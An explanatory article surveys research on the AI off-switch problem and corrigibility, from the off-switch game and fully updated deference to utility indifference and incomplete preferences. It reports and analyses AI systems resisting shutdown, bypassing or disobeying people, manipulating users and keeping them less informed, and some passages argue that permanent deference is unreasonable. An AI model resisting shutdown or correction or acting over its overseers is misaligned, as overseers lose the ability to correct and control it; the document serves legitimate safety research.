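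If Robbie considers all values from −40 to 60 equally likely, acting is worth 10 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth

$$\int_0^{60} \frac{u}{100}\,du = 18$$

The incentive to wait is 8, the expected harm that Harriet would prevent. This is a 40 per cent chance of a bad room multiplied by an average loss of 20.

The 8 is the value of the information in Harriet's decision, like the value of looking up her last trip. Robbie learns from her decision whether $U$ is above or below 0. Robbie's choice depends only on that, so learning $U$ exactly would be worth no more. Free information can't lower the expected value of a decision, and Robbie gets some by leaving the switch alone.

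This works only because Harriet's choice depends on $U$. If lightning had a 40 per cent chance of knocking Robbie out before it could book, regardless of what the room was worth, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Robbie should book at once. Robbie therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from Harriet. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine accept shutdown by adjusting a utility function that the machine treated as certain. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best produced a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

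The size of the incentive depends on how much doubt Robbie has. Suppose its belief about $U$ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1. The incentive is about 0.08 if the standard deviation is 1, and about 0.76 if it is 3. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, the incentive is about 0.0004. The theorem still holds in that case, but Robbie gains so little by waiting that a small departure from the assumptions could change its choice.

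Tolerating an off switch is only part of corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reproduces a list by Soares and colleagues in which a corrigible machine also doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The off-switch game has no moves that correspond to these behaviors.

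### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. The car is almost certain that it should drive there safely, and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in the driving, let alone respond to it sensibly. The argument rests on the toddler's lack of judgement, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

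Suppose, in the extreme case, that Robbie is certain the room is worth 10, and that Harriet approves good rooms 90 per cent of the time. Booking immediately is worth 10 and asking first is worth 9, so Robbie books without asking. A machine that is certain will act without asking if there is any chance that she will make a mistake. If she never made mistakes, Robbie would know her answer in advance and would be indifferent between asking and booking.

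Whether a robot defers can depend on how it learns. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a person first sends a robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot infers her tastes from these and then chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred, because it treated its estimate as the truth and treated her as fallible. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and it made little difference whether they calculated that uncertainty accurately or approximated it roughly.

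How many mistakes should an uncertain machine put up with? Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gave an answer meant to cover any belief and any kind of human error. It uses five numbers: the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average benefit $g$ if it is good, its average harm $h$ if it is bad, and the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that the person judges correctly in each case. The two main options are then worth

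$$\text{acting: } p\,g - (1-p)\,h \qquad\quad \text{waiting: } p\,r_+\,g - (1-p)(1-r_-)\,h$$

Waiting is better than acting if the harm the person would stop, $(1-p)\,r_-\,h$, is greater than the benefit she would block by mistake, $p\,(1-r_+)\,g$. This formula follows the theorem's proof, which has $1-r_-$ where the printed theorem has $r_-$.

In the hotel example, $p$ is 0.6, $g$ is 30 and $h$ is 20. If Harriet is right with the same probability $r$ in both cases, waiting is worth $26r - 8$. This is more than 10, the value of acting without asking, if $r$ is above about 69 per cent, so Robbie should ask her even if she gets three decisions in ten wrong. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 5 and Robbie should act without asking.

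Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible person as someone who, with some probability, acts as if she wanted the opposite of what she actually wants. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is an odd picture of human error. It does little harm when there are only two options, because the wrong one is also the worst one. A more serious problem is that the five numbers are sufficient only if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the stakes. Suppose a good room is equally likely to be worth 1 or 99, and Harriet turns down half of the rooms worth 1 but none of those worth 99. She judges good rooms correctly 75 per cent of the time and their average value is 50, so the formula gives her an average of 37.5 per good room. She would really get 49.75, because she only turns down rooms worth 1. A machine should therefore defer more to people who take care over big decisions than their error rate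 alone would justify.

A noisily rational person behaves in this way. She allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta U}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ again means fewer mistakes. If Robbie's belief is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to wait splits into two terms:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

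Here $C$ is the event that Harriet overrules what Robbie would have done alone, and $\pi'$ is the rate at which her approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. The second term is the value Robbie would lose if Harriet overruled Robbie at random. The first term is the value Robbie gains because she is more likely to approve better actions, and it grows with Robbie's uncertainty. With $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ all equal to 1, the incentive is about 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125, so Robbie acts without asking.

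Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found exactly where the balance tips. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}$$

With $\mu$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, Robbie waits if its standard deviation is at least 1.41. At a standard deviation of 3, the incentive to wait is about 0.60, compared with 0.76 if Harriet never made mistakes. When Robbie doesn't wait, it acts if $\mu$ is positive and switches itself off if $\mu$ is negative.

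Making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants can make it defer more, but it can also make it less useful. Suppose the right standard deviation is 1, but designers set it to 3. Robbie now waits for Harriet's approval, and she gets about 0.87 on average instead of 1. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding enough uncertainty to guarantee a given incentive to wait reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

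Human error can also stop machines from deferring when several answer to the same person. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents can each launch an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to make a small profit and the other's to make a small loss, and if both campaigns run, they split a fixed budget. Either agent would wait for the marketing manager's approval if the other were switched off, but when both are on, both launch without asking. If an agent waits, the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign, and launching prevents this. Both agents expect to do worse than if both had waited, with payoffs of −0.10 instead of 0.39 for one and 0.10 instead of 0.40 for the other.

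If the manager never made mistakes, neither agent would have a reason to launch early, since waiting leaves her every option that launching does. The problem also disappears if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. In this example, each agent on its own would only slightly prefer waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so a small change could make it act. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same effect with many other ways of combining the two values.

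### The price of a question

Answering a question takes time and attention, even for a person who never makes mistakes. If that time and attention is worth $c$ to her, Robbie should ask only when the incentive to wait is greater than $c$. In the hotel example, it should ask if $c$ is less than 8. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a $c$ of 0.001 is enough to stop it asking.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks its owner whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. To serve its owner well, it would have to do some things without asking.

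In the game, acting without asking is the same move as disabling the off switch, but a real robot could do the first without resisting shutdown. A robot that rinses a plate unasked may still stop as soon as its owner tells it to. Benavoli and colleagues equate not deferring with disabling the switch, and they prove that if communication carries any penalty, a machine with no uncertainty will always disable it, even when the person is perfectly rational. If not deferring means only acting without asking, the result shows only that a machine with nothing to learn won't accept a penalty to ask.

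A machine with many decisions ahead of it has another reason to stay on. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two actions, worth −1 and +1 to the person. The machine proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. It can infer that this action is bad, but it has learned nothing about the other. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the instruction, do nothing in this round and propose the other action in the next.

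A small change to the game, letting the person also answer "wait", fixes this. She will say "wait" whenever the robot has something better to propose, so an order to shut down means that nothing the robot could do is worth doing. A robot that trusts her judgement then has no reason to stay on.

Unfortunately, the fix relies on her judging everything the robot might do, and people are bad at evaluating long, complicated plans. The more complex the plan, the more reason the robot has to suspect that an order to shut down is a mistake. It could ask about one simple step at a time to get more reliable answers, but longer tasks would then require more questions and more effort to answer them.

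Freedman and Gleave conclude that the original theorem is fragile, but they note that the robots in their examples mostly failed in mild ways. A robot that ignored a shutdown order typically paused or looked for more information, and was unlikely to take the action the person had just refused. They therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, although nobody has yet worked out what degree would be enough.

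### Obeying orders and serving preferences

So far Harriet has only approved or stopped Robbie's plans. She might also give it orders, and following them isn't always the best way to serve her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever looks best for her. If the second robot has a correct model and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, it does at least as well as the first on average. The two robots behave identically only if the person always gives the best possible order.

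Suppose Harriet has a fixed preference for either tea or coffee, and orders the drink she prefers 80 per cent of the time. Robbie initially considers both preferences equally likely. Harriet orders tea nine times and then coffee once. Each tea order multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by four, and the coffee order divides them by four, so the odds are now $4^8$, or more than 65,000, to 1. An obedient robot would bring her coffee, which is almost certainly not the drink she prefers. A robot that inferred her preference from all ten orders would do better by bringing tea.

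Like the assistance game, this model assumes that preferences are constant. If Harriet asks for coffee simply because she feels like it today, Robbie will treat the request as a mistake and bring her tea.

In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When people made more mistakes, their orders were less informative and the robot took longer to learn from them, but it eventually gained more by disobeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers can't get both full obedience and the best performance unless the person is perfectly rational.

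These gains depend on the robot's model of the person. When the model left out features she cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the obedient robot. It is therefore safer to include too many features in the model than too few.

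Milli and colleagues also found a simpler robot that is less sensitive to some errors. It uses maximum likelihood, picking the preferences that would make the person's orders most probable and ignoring any prior. If it has the wrong value for how often she makes mistakes, its estimates all grow or shrink by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. It also follows a person's first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best one.

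The second property gives the robot a way to notice that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, the robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

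### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, Harriet knows everything that matters, but a capable machine will often have information that she lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that such a machine may act without consulting her even if she is perfectly rational, asking her carries no penalty and its only aim is her payoff.

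In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. Only the assistant can see which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these payoffs:

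| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system merely fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth +3 or −5 to her, an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she approves. Across the two versions, she therefore gets 1 on average.

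The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff is now

$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}$$

The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0. She would refuse it because she can't tell it apart from the modern code that would crash her computer. The assistant can see that the code is legacy, so it knows that refusing would be a mistake if she had version 1.0. On version 2.0 it runs legacy code that does no good, but she would have approved that anyway.

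One player's information is redundant if the other player would learn nothing new about the payoffs from it. If the machine's information is redundant, as in the original off-switch game, there is a best policy in which the machine always waits. But if the person's information is redundant, there is a best policy in which the machine never waits. Neither result requires the better-informed player to know everything.

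Full communication can make information redundant. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. The assistant could then always wait for her decision.

Between these extremes, one might expect a machine to defer more as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

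| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. She refuses if it starts with 1, where the average payoff is −0.75, and approves if it starts with 2. The assistant does best by waiting every time, for an average payoff of 1. If she then learns the full version number, she still refuses on 1.0 but now approves on 1.1, where the average is +0.5. The assistant now does best by running type A code without asking, which gives an average of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting.

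If the assistant runs type A code without asking, it overrides all her refusals of that code. Originally this would have gained 1 on version 1.0 and lost 2 on version 1.1, so it wasn't worth doing. Once she approves the code on version 1.1 herself, the only refusal left to override is the mistaken one on version 1.0. Her improved decisions therefore make it less risky for the assistant to bypass her.

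Giving the machine less information or letting it say more can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the machine always waits for the person, but hardly ever waits once it has one extra message it can send her. A message too short to convey everything may still make a better joint plan possible, and that plan may require the machine to act alone in most cases. When the machine does ask, the person can infer something about what it has seen from the fact that it asked.

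Some people wouldn't draw any conclusions from a machine asking them what to do. Garber and colleagues found that giving these people more information can make the machine defer less to them too. It can even leave them worse off, which could give the machine a reason to keep them less informed. If a person does draw the right conclusions from being asked, extra information never lowers the average payoff of the best joint policy. All of these examples are constructed, and nobody knows how common such cases are in practice.

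### Whether less deference is a fault

By the model's standards, the assistant in the File Deletion Game does nothing wrong. In all four cases, the person does at least as well as she would if the assistant always waited, and in one case she does better. A rule that forced the assistant to ask every time would leave her worse off by 0.75 on average.

Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything a person wants. She might, for example, want a say in what runs on her own computer, even when her answer would be wrong. The payoff table leaves this out. If having a say mattered more to her than the benefit of the deleted files, the policy worth 7/4 would be worse for her than the one worth 1.

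Running code without permission also creates a problem of trust, because she can't tell whether the assistant correctly recognised legacy code or something had gone wrong with it. If well-designed machines never bypassed people, any attempt to do so would be a warning sign. Once good machines sometimes do it too, she loses a way of telling them from bad ones, and the payoffs of a single game don't include that loss.

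In this game, she doesn't have to choose between deference and performance if the assistant tells her which code it has. It can then wait every time, and she gets 2 instead of 7/4. Where explaining takes little effort, designers should prefer a machine that explains and waits to one that acts silently. This becomes harder when a machine has more information than it can explain, or more than the person has time to follow. She then has to rely on the machine's estimate of what is good for her, and a machine that is confident in a wrong estimate will act without waiting for her just as readily as one that is right.

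## Does deference survive full learning or a wrong starting model?

Robbie could lose its reason to wait for Harriet if it learned so much that her decisions gave it no new information, or if it started with a model that excluded the truth. Russell's critics expect both from a very capable machine, so they think it would stop deferring just when people most needed it to.

### Correction by the creators' standard

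In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents normally have reasons to resist one. By this definition, the creators judge what counts as a correction. A machine that accepts shutdown only when it expects shutdown to serve its creators' preferences is relying on its own judgement, as Robbie did in the off-switch game, so it cooperates only while its judgement agrees with theirs.

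Soares and colleagues studied a small part of the problem, a single shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that would make a machine:

1. shut down if someone presses the button
2. have no reason to prevent the press
3. have no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it
4. build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too
5. pursue its normal task in all other respects

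They found no function that met all five requirements. They also doubted that uncertainty about utility would help, nearly two years before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game. In their example, a machine maximises the inner satisfaction of all humans but is uncertain how to do so, for instance whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. Its programmers planned to stop anything alarming by telling it that they were dissatisfied, but the machine would use this only as evidence about which drug to choose. Every hypothesis it considers assumes that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise, so it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

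### Five policies and a sixth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of that paper, and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this objection into a general argument. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains it with a machine that considers it equally likely that each of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, is the right one. No outcome does well on more than one of them. The machine comes to favour $U_1$ and starts to pursue it, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong, which leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ with a probability of one half each.

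Suppose that the machine could score 100 on any one function by concentrating on it, while people left to themselves would score 60 on whichever function is right. The machine has five policies:

| Policy | If $U_2$ is right | If $U_3$ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing $U_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue $U_2$ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursue $U_3$ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
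| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Shutdown is best, even though people are much less capable than the machine, because they will pursue the right objective. More uncertainty strengthens the case for shutdown. With ten candidates left, a guess would score 10 on average, so people would only have to score more than 10. The argument depends on the machine having no good compromise. If it could score 70 on both functions at once, it would do that and stay on.

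But the machine may also have a sixth policy, which is to avoid shutdown, learn which function is right and then pursue it. If it would find the right function with probability $q$ and otherwise score 0, this policy is worth $100q$, which is more than 60 if $q$ is above 60 per cent. A machine that is good at learning will therefore prefer it to shutdown. The machine has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it finishes learning, if it can foresee that staying on will lead to a higher score later.

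This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, because in that game Harriet's choice depended on exactly the quantity Robbie was trying to maximise. In Arbital's example, people follow their own values, which only tend to match the function the machine treats as correct. Once the machine has learned all it can about its target, it treats any further attempt to shut it down as a human mistake and won't defer to it.

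Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but unsure what that colour is. People tell it that it should let them shut it down, because they would go on to make many things in the right colour. Instead, it asks them what the colour is, and when they answer red, it makes red paperclips.

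### Doubt that no evidence could settle

Giving the machine a question that it can never answer would not keep it deferring. Shutdown was attractive only because people would then pursue whichever of $U_2$ and $U_3$ was right. If people would do that, the machine can learn which one is right by watching them. So if it believes that it can never learn this by watching people, it must also believe that they wouldn't reliably pursue the right one, and it gains nothing by handing over to them.

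The machine might also have doubts that are unrelated to human behaviour or anything else it could observe. It would then average over the possibilities, as Robbie did when it expected no more information about Harriet, and act like a machine with a fixed objective.

Arbital therefore proposes judging a learning machine by the utility function $T$ that remains after the machine has taken account of all the evidence it can get and averaged over any remaining doubt. If a capable machine can predict that it will end up pursuing $T$ if humans don't interfere, it will resist shutdown about as much as if its designers had given it $T$ at the start. It also has a reason to stop them from changing its learning rule, because a new rule would lead it to a different utility function.

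To avoid this, the machine would have to believe that its reasoning about values goes wrong even after it has allowed for the possibility of going wrong. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the fatal one. Nobody has yet turned the comparison into a design.

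### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a small game to show what a wrong starting model can do. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The person knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50 to her. She recommends an action, and the machine then decides.

In 10 per cent of machines, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. A faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever $\theta$ is. If the person recommends the safe action, the machine treats her recommendation as a slip, because nobody with the reward function it assumes would recommend that action, so her advice can't reveal the error.

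The chance that the machine is faulty and $\theta$ is 1 is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. This case contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the value of the game. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the game is worth less than zero whatever the person does. Even if she always gives the right advice, it is worth 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05. Carey chose the 10 per cent figure, and with these payoffs the game would be worth more than zero if fewer than about 6 per cent of machines were faulty.

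Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the machine has started on the risky course. This doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, since a faulty machine still expects to gain by carrying on. If the designers hard-code obedience to the order, the person can simply recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores her. Working machines then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, so the game is worth 0.9.

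The improvement lasts only as long as the machine can't avoid situations in which she can order it to shut down. If it can avoid them, a faulty machine has a reason to do so, because it thinks the order could only be a mistake, and the result is again −2.5. Designers could offer the machine a large reward for shutting down, but working machines would then shut down too, and the game would be worth 0.

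Milli and colleagues' check for missing features wouldn't catch every such error. In Carey's example, the machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The person always takes the good action during the trial period, so the machine predicts her choices perfectly and passes the check, but it then takes the bad action.

The theorems about deference assume that the machine starts with a correct model and reasons correctly from it. But a shutdown button is meant to work when other things have failed. Carey would rather rely on a small module that engineers can verify and that overrides the rest of the system when someone orders a shutdown, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. Some part of the machine still has to be right, but that part is much smaller than a complete model of human preferences.

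### Is the prior the real problem?

Russell answered Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published in October 2022. He objected that MIRI's example makes the machine "100% certain of a very bad U". This can happen only if the designers gave zero probability to everything except a universe full of paperclips in one of three colours. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so no evidence could correct such a machine. But Russell thinks nobody should build a machine with that prior.

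His reply becomes stronger if we repair Arbital's example so that one of the three functions really is what people want. Suppose the machine judges that staying on and learning will score 90 for them, compared with 60 after a shutdown. If it is right, a shutdown would leave them worse off by their own standards. If it is wrong, we should look for the cause of its false belief. The cause could be a bad prior, a fault in the code, or developers selecting machines for effective action more than for accurate belief. These are serious problems, but none of them arises because the machine learned too much.

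One can also argue that permanent deference is unreasonable to ask for. If a machine has learned what people value, it does at least as well as their corrections would, and it will eventually notice this. A rational machine could let people change its mind forever, whatever they said, only by ignoring what it knows about them. On this view, the machine is corrigible enough if it keeps responding to well-founded corrections.

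Such a machine could even recover from a gap in its list of hypotheses. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to having missed something important about human values. Suppose also that a frightened attempt to shut it down has a probability of one half if it has missed something, and one in a thousand if it hasn't. Each independent attempt then multiplies the odds that it has missed something by 500, so after three attempts the odds are about 125 to 1 in favour.

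This works only if the machine has a catch-all hypothesis that something else matters, and a rule for what to do when that hypothesis becomes likely. Designers would have to add the rule, such as to stop and look for new hypotheses, because the catch-all doesn't specify which outcomes are better. The machine also has to rule out the possibility that people are confused. If it considers confusion more likely than a gap in its own understanding, and confused people would try to shut it down as often as people who were right, no number of shutdown attempts will change that judgment.

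Whether it is enough for a machine's values to be close to people's depends on how closeness is measured. Russell gave Yudkowsky the example of a prior that rules out people's true utility function but includes one that differs by 0.1 per cent. People would then get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. This is right if the 0.1 per cent measures what people lose once the machine has done its best. But two functions can also agree about 99.9 per cent of ordinary situations and disagree completely about which outcome is best, and then closeness doesn't ensure a good outcome. Yudkowsky expects that any rule people currently know how to write would lead to a function whose best outcome destroys everything they value.

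A more modest hope is that cognitive science will keep pace with AI, so that people always have a model of human values good enough for the machines of the time. This could work for a short period, or for longer if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. It also helps that some human preferences are very easy to learn. For example, a machine that started with any sensible prior would become sure that people don't want to be killed.

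All these replies rely on a learning rule that gets close enough to the right values given enough evidence. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they doubted they could write such a rule and wanted protection in case they got it wrong. Uncertainty about utility doesn't give them that protection, because it corrects only the errors that the learning rule can detect. With a rule they could trust, they would need the protection much less. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect rule would produce a machine nobody needed to stop, but says this "would not have solved corrigibility".

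The main question is therefore whether anyone can write a prior and a learning rule that lead to the right values, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter. Russell compares this to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Nobody could guess the answer, but a short procedure will find it, so writing the procedure is real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but denies that anyone knows the rule. Square-root procedures have also been proved correct, and nobody has a comparable proof for learning values. A further question is whether people's behaviour contains enough information to identify their values.

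Until someone settles this, deference based on uncertainty is only as reliable as the machine's starting model. It can still be useful for machines that have a lot left to learn, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. Researchers have tried to base deference on other things, usually by requiring the machine to be right about something simpler than the whole of human values.

### Making the machine indifferent

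A machine resists shutdown if it expects more utility when nobody presses the shutdown button, and tries to cause shutdown if it expects more when somebody does. Soares and colleagues therefore looked at making the expected utility the same in both cases.

Suppose the machine's task is worth 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button, and the chance of a press is one half. The machine can reduce that chance to 10 per cent by giving up 1 of the task's value. If being shut down is worth 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average and interfering is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the machine would interfere. If being shut down is worth 20, the machine would instead give up 1 to make a press more likely. If being shut down is worth 10, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and interfering is worth only 9.1.

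The balance has to hold as the machine's prospects change, so the utility function includes a correction. Let $U_N$ be the normal utility function and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after the machine has taken action $a$, the machine receives $U_S$ plus

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

This compensates it exactly for what it would otherwise have expected. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any amount of $U_N$, however small, to change the chance of a press. Unlike Robbie, it needn't be uncertain about anything or regard people as well informed.

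The compensation also removes any reason to prepare for shutdown, because until someone presses the button, the machine behaves as if it believed nobody ever would. If it writes software for heavy equipment, it won't accept even a tiny delay to make the equipment stop on command. Its helpers may therefore disobey shutdown commands, which breaks the fourth requirement.

The machine can also have a reason to bring about its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the machine only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, then no press means heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The correction then guarantees 10 after a press as well, so the machine's expected utility rises from 5 to 10 even though the coin's odds haven't changed.

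Carey found a similar weakness in a simpler version, which rewards the machine for shutting down with only what it would have expected on reaching the button. This works if avoiding the button would leave the machine slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the machine slightly better off.

A later version, causal indifference, has the machine plan for both possible instructions while ignoring any effect of its actions on which one it gets. This gives it a reason to build helpers that can also shut down. It still has no reason to make sure people know enough to give the right instruction.

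### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what a machine and a person would have to do together for shutdown to keep the person safe. They call a machine shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person asks the machine to shut down, it does so, along with any helpers it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the machine makes sure that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, carrying on would be worse for her than stopping.
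- **Caution:** on average, shutting the machine down never leaves the person below a neutral level of 0.

The last condition prevents a machine from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off.

They prove that the person's expected utility is then at least 0. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the machine to stop, and an obedient machine stops. Expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the machine always shut down, and caution ensures that shutting down gives at least 0. The proof doesn't use the machine's objective or beliefs, so it applies both to a machine that has finished learning and to one that started with a bad prior.

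Carey and Everitt compare this with a machine that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot whose user may or may not value the conversation. One version follows the user's instructions without manipulating them. Another manipulates the user, works out what they really want, reverses their instruction and stops at the right times. Both versions currently serve the user. But if the user comes to care only that the chatbot does what they ask, the manipulative version harms them.

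They prove more generally that a machine is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, under every change in people's values and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact, people are at least as well off as they would be under shutdown. Following instructions therefore protects people when they change their minds, in a way that correctly guessing their current values doesn't.

An assistance-game machine meets the weaker standard of stopping when it should if it has learned the person's values, controls its own shutdown, knows everything she has observed about the situation, and is never asked by her to shut down unnecessarily. These four conditions hold only in restricted circumstances. Carey and Everitt offer another algorithm, which maximises any chosen objective subject to the three conditions and produces a shutdown-instructable machine whenever one is possible.

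The difficulty is now in the definitions of vigilance and caution, which refer to the person's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could have the machine maximise it. Carey and Everitt admit this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person or favouring actions that people can reverse. But their theorem requires the person to be vigilant with probability 1, and nobody knows how close an approximation has to be. The person also has to supervise the machine constantly, and the machine could still manipulate her about things other than shutdown, as long as it also did enough good.

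### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown why ordinary preferences cause trouble with shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* presents his result for a machine that can leave a button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Under six assumptions, the machine will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause a press. In both cases, this is because it prefers a higher chance of the outcome it considers better.

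Five of the assumptions, such as transitivity, are standard or nearly so. The sixth is that the machine's preferences depend on where its actions lead and not on whether it has interfered with the button. David Thorstad, who wrote the paper, questions how much this result shows about real machines. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. A machine could likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop when asked.

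Under Thornley's own proposal, the machine ranks outcomes in which it runs for equally long, but has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this would not require the machine to be uncertain about its objective. A machine could be certain that it wanted paperclips, and be wrong to want them, and still have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

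Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose a machine is indifferent between making 3 paperclips in a short run and 10 in a long one, but prefers 4 in a short run to 3. By transitivity, it must also prefer 4 in a short run to 10 in a long one, so a single extra paperclip gives it a reason to cause its own shutdown. If it instead has no preference between the short run and the long one, adding a paperclip to either needn't create one. It can then lack a preference between any short run and any long one, while still preferring more paperclips among runs of the same length.

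A machine could avoid the theorem this way, but designers would still have to produce such preferences in a real system. They would also need a rule for choosing between options the machine can't rank that doesn't bring the missing preferences back. The machine would also lose some usefulness. In the off-switch game, Robbie had a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from Harriet. A machine with no preference about how long it runs has no such reason to protect itself from either. Thorstad argues more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance a lot, and that stronger evidence of the danger is needed to tell whether that loss is justified.

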